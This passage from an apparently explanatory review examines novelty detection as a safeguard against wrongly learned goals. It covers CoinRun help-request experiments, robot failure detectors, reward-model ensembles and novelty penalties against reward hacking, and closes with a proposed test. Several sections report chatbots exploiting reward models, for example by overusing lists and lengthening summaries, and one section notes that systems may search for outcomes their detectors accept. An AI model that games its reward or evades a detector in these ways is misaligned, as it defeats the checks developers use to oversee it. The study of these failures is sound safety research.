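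Five of the detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its own action, such as the probability of its most likely action. Two others used Deep SVDD, one on the screen image and the other on the agent's internal features. Deep SVDD trains a neural network to map familiar inputs close to a central point, then scores a new input by its distance from that point.

All seven improved on the agent acting alone, and Deep SVDD on the agent's features did best. But asking for help at random moments worked about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the uncertainty scores. The uncertainty scores triggered requests most often at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin. Random requests brought in the expert early in the level. Deep SVDD also triggered requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between those requests and the appearance of the coin.

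To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers used the levels with moved coins to train two rules for when to ask for help, which a real developer usually couldn't do. The rule given the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule given the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where the coin often was. Both rules did much better than every detector, and better than the expert playing alone.

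Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. Running right already earned full reward in training, so the agent didn't need to represent it. Langosco and colleagues provide some evidence against that conclusion, since their agent missed the coin less often than they calculated an agent unable to see coins would. But *CoinRun* (2023), which found a 3.63% advantage for a standard agent, gives avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends as a plausible sole cause of it.

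Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. They penalized each method for every step that the expert controlled. They had to set the methods' thresholds without access to the expert or the test tasks, so they used a deliberately undertrained agent as a stand-in for the struggling one and the fully trained agent as its expert. None of the 23 methods was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert for help at random, with a tuned probability, beat more elaborate methods in several.

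Scores computed from the logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Deep SVDD was the only dedicated novelty detector in the comparison, so another might have done better. There was room for improvement, because rules trained on the test tasks themselves did substantially better in 10 environments.

### Robots that stop before they fail

Robot researchers have measured novelty and failure separately. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) trains its detector only on successful runs, because failures may be too varied to list. This applies the conservative proposal to a robot's behaviour, with past successes as the examples.

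Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested several such detectors on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They varied the conditions, for example by changing the block size, and sorted the runs by whether the conditions were familiar and whether the robot succeeded, which gives the same four combinations as the tidy rooms.

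Their novelty score uses a fixed network with random weights. They train a second network to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network does this well on familiar observations and poorly on others, so its error serves as the score. Both networks work on features from the robot's own image encoder. They also measure how uncertain the robot is about what to do, by sampling many possible action sequences and computing their entropy. The table compares alarms averaged over the five tasks:

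| When the alarm sounds | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Observation is far from clusters of familiar ones | 98% | 76% |
| Observation is novel or actions are uncertain | 93% | 57% |
| Observation is novel and actions are uncertain | 91% | 35% |

The first row shows an earlier detector that uses only novelty. It caught nearly every failure, but it also flagged three-quarters of the successes, many of which happened in unfamiliar conditions that the robot could handle. Requiring both novelty and action uncertainty removed more than half of those false alarms while still catching 91% of failures. Novelty did improve the combination, which had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 74% for action uncertainty alone and 67% for the researchers' novelty score alone.

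Even the combined alarm flagged 35% of successful runs, although the researchers set its thresholds to flag between 1% and 10%. That limit is guaranteed only for successes in familiar conditions, and the type of threshold that gave the 35% doesn't guarantee it even then. A type with a conformal guarantee flagged 16% of successes but caught only 72% of failures. The results are also slightly optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and the length of the averaging window based on performance on the same five tasks.

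### Acting only where plausible goals agree

Taylor et al. also discuss the "Knows What It Knows" learner, which keeps every hypothesis consistent with its examples. It answers only when all those hypotheses agree and otherwise asks a person, so its caution doesn't depend on measuring how closely a new input resembles the examples.

For tidy rooms, one hypothesis might be that the floor is clear and another that everything is in its proper place. A tidy room with a new sofa fits both, so the robot goes ahead. The emptied room fits only the first, so the robot asks. The same is true of the hidden mess, provided that the robot knows about the cupboard. All four verdicts are sensible only because the list includes a good hypothesis. Taylor et al. note that the method's guarantees need the correct hypothesis to be in the set, and that efficient algorithms existed only for simple sets.

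Reward models provide a large-scale test of a practical version of this question. To train a chatbot, developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train a network, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted rewards, or have it write $N$ answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward (best-of-$N$). The reward model is a goal concept learned from examples. Optimisation tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly, so the predicted reward can rise while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

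In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data and lowered the combined reward when the models disagreed, as is done with ensembles of value networks in offline reinforcement learning. One version uses the lowest of the five rewards, and another subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance from the mean. Suppose the models give one answer rewards of 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9, and a second answer rewards of 7, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.2 against 2.0, because one model scores it far too high. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first answer scores 1.99 and the second −0.68. Using the lowest reward also ranks the first answer higher, 1.8 to 1.

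Coste and colleagues measured the true quality of each answer with a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In best-of-$N$ with up to 12,500 answers per question, neither cautious method showed any overoptimisation. Using an ensemble improved final quality by up to about 30%, or 75% when a quarter of the training comparisons had the wrong label. When they trained the chatbot itself, preventing overoptimisation required both an ensemble and a small penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which made the answers noticeably worse.

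Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from human annotators and were less optimistic. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pre-trained networks five times. The models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, but their scores differed on the answers that optimisation produced. Scores differed more between models built on different pre-trained networks, so those models made better ensembles. In best-of-$N$ on a summarisation task, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, against 87.3% for an ensemble built on a single pre-trained network and 85.3% for the average single model.

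Some reward hacking remained because all the models in the ensemble made the same mistake. After a chatbot was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can estimate uncertainty well near a decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where the models may all extrapolate in the same way.

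A novelty score would also have trouble catching the lists. One in twelve of the examples was in list form, so a list is not strange by itself. The difference was in how often the chatbot used lists, and a check on single answers could accept every one of them, as with the keys and chests.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, provide the most direct evidence for the proposal. They apply a novelty penalty to best-of-$N$. They first sample a language model's answers to ordinary questions and train a small network $P$ to predict the features $T$ that the reward model computes for each answer. For a new answer $y$ to a question $x$, they use the score

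$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. The subtracted term is large when an answer's features are unlike those of typical answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system chooses among 512 candidates:

| Choosing by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
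|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Novelty penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward with the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

The reward model was so misleading on BigBench-Hard that choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward worked far better than using the reward at all. The penalty network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, yet it remained useful on questions quite unlike those in its training data.

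The penalty's advantage is smaller when the reward model is used with its best number of candidates. On GSM8K, the reward model then reached 79.3%, compared with 82.6% for reward and penalty together. Part of the gain may also come from format. Yu and colleagues show a long, wrong answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 and the penalty moved down to 996th. The answer lacked the required line with the final number, which they suggest is why it looked unfamiliar. Detecting missing formatting is useful, but it doesn't test whether the reasoning is correct.

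With 512 candidates and the same penalty weight, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% when the small network predicted the reward model's features and 74.9% when it predicted random features. A larger network predicted the reward model's features more accurately but gave a slightly worse penalty, because it also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, changed the reward model itself to make unfamiliar answers easier to detect. Their training maximises

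$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the pair of answers, $Y$ is which one people preferred, and $S$ is the model's internal summary of the answers. $I$ measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The first term rewards the model for keeping information that predicts human preferences, and the second penalises it for keeping anything else. When the chatbot began to exploit this reward model, many of its answers appeared as outliers in the space of $S$. The researchers didn't see this pattern in reward models trained without the second term.

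A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), measures the effect with the Mahalanobis distance. It fits a Gaussian to summaries of the chatbot's answers from before reward training and converts each later answer's distance into a p-value. An answer with a p-value below 0.01 counts as an outlier, so about 1% of normal answers would be outliers if the summaries were Gaussian. If 150 of 1,000 new answers were outliers, that would be 15 times the expected share, and a developer could stop training. The researchers found that exploitative answers were consistently outliers across four language models and 15 datasets, while other answers from the trained chatbot stayed near the original ones.

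This supports the proposal, with two reservations. GPT-4, another language model, labelled the exploitative answers, so errors it misses could count as normal answers. The p-values also assume a Gaussian distribution, which image features often don't follow, though a conformal rank among held-out answers could replace that assumption.

### The case for a partial safeguard

The best argument for a novelty score is that some mistakes, such as throwing furniture out of a window, are hard to undo and do far more harm than a needless pause. A score with poor error rates can therefore still be worthwhile. Suppose a robot considers 1,000 plans, 50 of which would fail, and its alarm has the same error rates as Römer and colleagues' combined detector. It would stop about 45 of the failures, but also 333 good plans that a person would then have to review. The alarm is worthwhile if a failure is more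 than about eight times as bad as a stop.

But if only one plan in 1,000 would fail, the same alarm is worthwhile only when a failure is more than about 385 times as bad as a stop. It is therefore better suited to rare, irreversible actions than to every step the robot takes.

A novelty score also needs no list of bad outcomes. A designer who anticipates furniture being thrown out of the window may not anticipate it being burned in the fireplace, but a novelty score could flag the unfurnished room in either case. Optimisation often produces unusual outcomes, for which a goal concept is least reliable. This is why the penalty helped Yu and colleagues more as the number of candidates grew.

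A novelty score could lower an outcome's reward instead of ruling the outcome out. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the reward model's single number with a probability distribution over rewards and lowering the effective reward when the distribution is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses the median reward and the width of a prediction interval. An answer with a median of 3 and an interval from −4 to 5 could then count for less than one with a median of 2.5 and an interval from 2 to 3. An unfamiliar but clearly good outcome could still be chosen, which a strict boundary would prevent.

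### The case against

The strongest objection is that the detector and the goal concept can miss the same things. If the examples show only photographs of rooms, neither learns anything about cupboards. If the detector uses the agent's features, it also misses whatever the agent never learned to represent, such as the coin. In these cases the detector fails for the same reason as the goal concept, so it gives much less protection than an independent check would.

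Features from a separate, broadly pre-trained network might avoid part of this problem, but they would also respond to many differences unrelated to the goal. Trinh and colleagues suggest that their detector on raw images did little because the coin takes up few pixels compared with the background, ground and monsters.

Another objection is that people often want outcomes unlike the examples. A robot that only recreates familiar rooms won't produce a better arrangement, and a chatbot that only writes typical answers can't improve much on them. Eisenstein and colleagues make this point about penalties for departing from the original chatbot, since developers want departures when they can be confident that the answers are better.

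Caution during one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that learn first from fixed data and then from the rewards of a learned model. It argues that a more conservative first stage, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, can amplify reward hacking in the second stage because of outputs unlike the reward model's training data, although developers tend to assume it makes that stage safer. A novelty limit might therefore have to stay in place for as long as the system keeps learning.

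Developers can also improve the learned goal itself. Adding a few varied levels made the CoinRun agent pursue the coin much more reliably. The ACE agent in *CoinRun* kept learning on the levels with moved coins, without any reward information, and its developers report that it generalised to the coin. Both approaches remove a failure that a novelty score can at best interrupt, but the developer must obtain suitable examples or let the system practise where mistakes are harmless.

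### A test that could decide

Experiments so far answer parts of the question. The CoinRun tests involve a wrongly learned goal but use only one type of novelty detector. The robot tests separate novelty from failure, but they mostly measure whether a robot is competent. A better test would use simulated homes, where the simulator records the state of every cupboard and researchers can check whether a room is really tidy.

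1. Train a goal classifier on photographs of tidy and untidy rooms, and set every detector's threshold using spare tidy rooms only.
2. Let the robot choose the plan with the best predicted result from 1, 8, 64 or 512 candidates, so that the pressure on the goal classifier increases.
3. Label each chosen outcome by whether it resembles the examples and whether it meets the goal, and report the four combinations separately.
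4. Allow every method to stop the same share of plans, for example 20%.
5. Compare novelty scores with random stops, with the goal classifier's own confidence and with disagreement between several goal classifiers.

Stopping 20% of plans at random prevents about 20% of failures, so a novelty score has to do clearly better than that. The researchers would need about 290 failures per method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that prevents 30% of failures from one that prevents 20%. They should run the novelty scores on three kinds of features: those of the goal classifier, a separate pre-trained network, and a model that predicts what the robot would see if it opened the cupboards.

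A system may also search for outcomes that its detector accepts, so the test should include runs that use the detector while choosing a plan as well as runs that use it only to check the plan afterwards.

The proposal would pass if a novelty score prevented more failures than confidence or disagreement did at the same stop rate, and kept that advantage up to 512 candidates. It would fail if most stops fell on tidy rooms with new furniture, or if random stops prevented as many failures. The result for hidden messes matters most for choosing features. If only the model that predicts the inside of the cupboards detects them, designers should improve that model before refining the novelty score.
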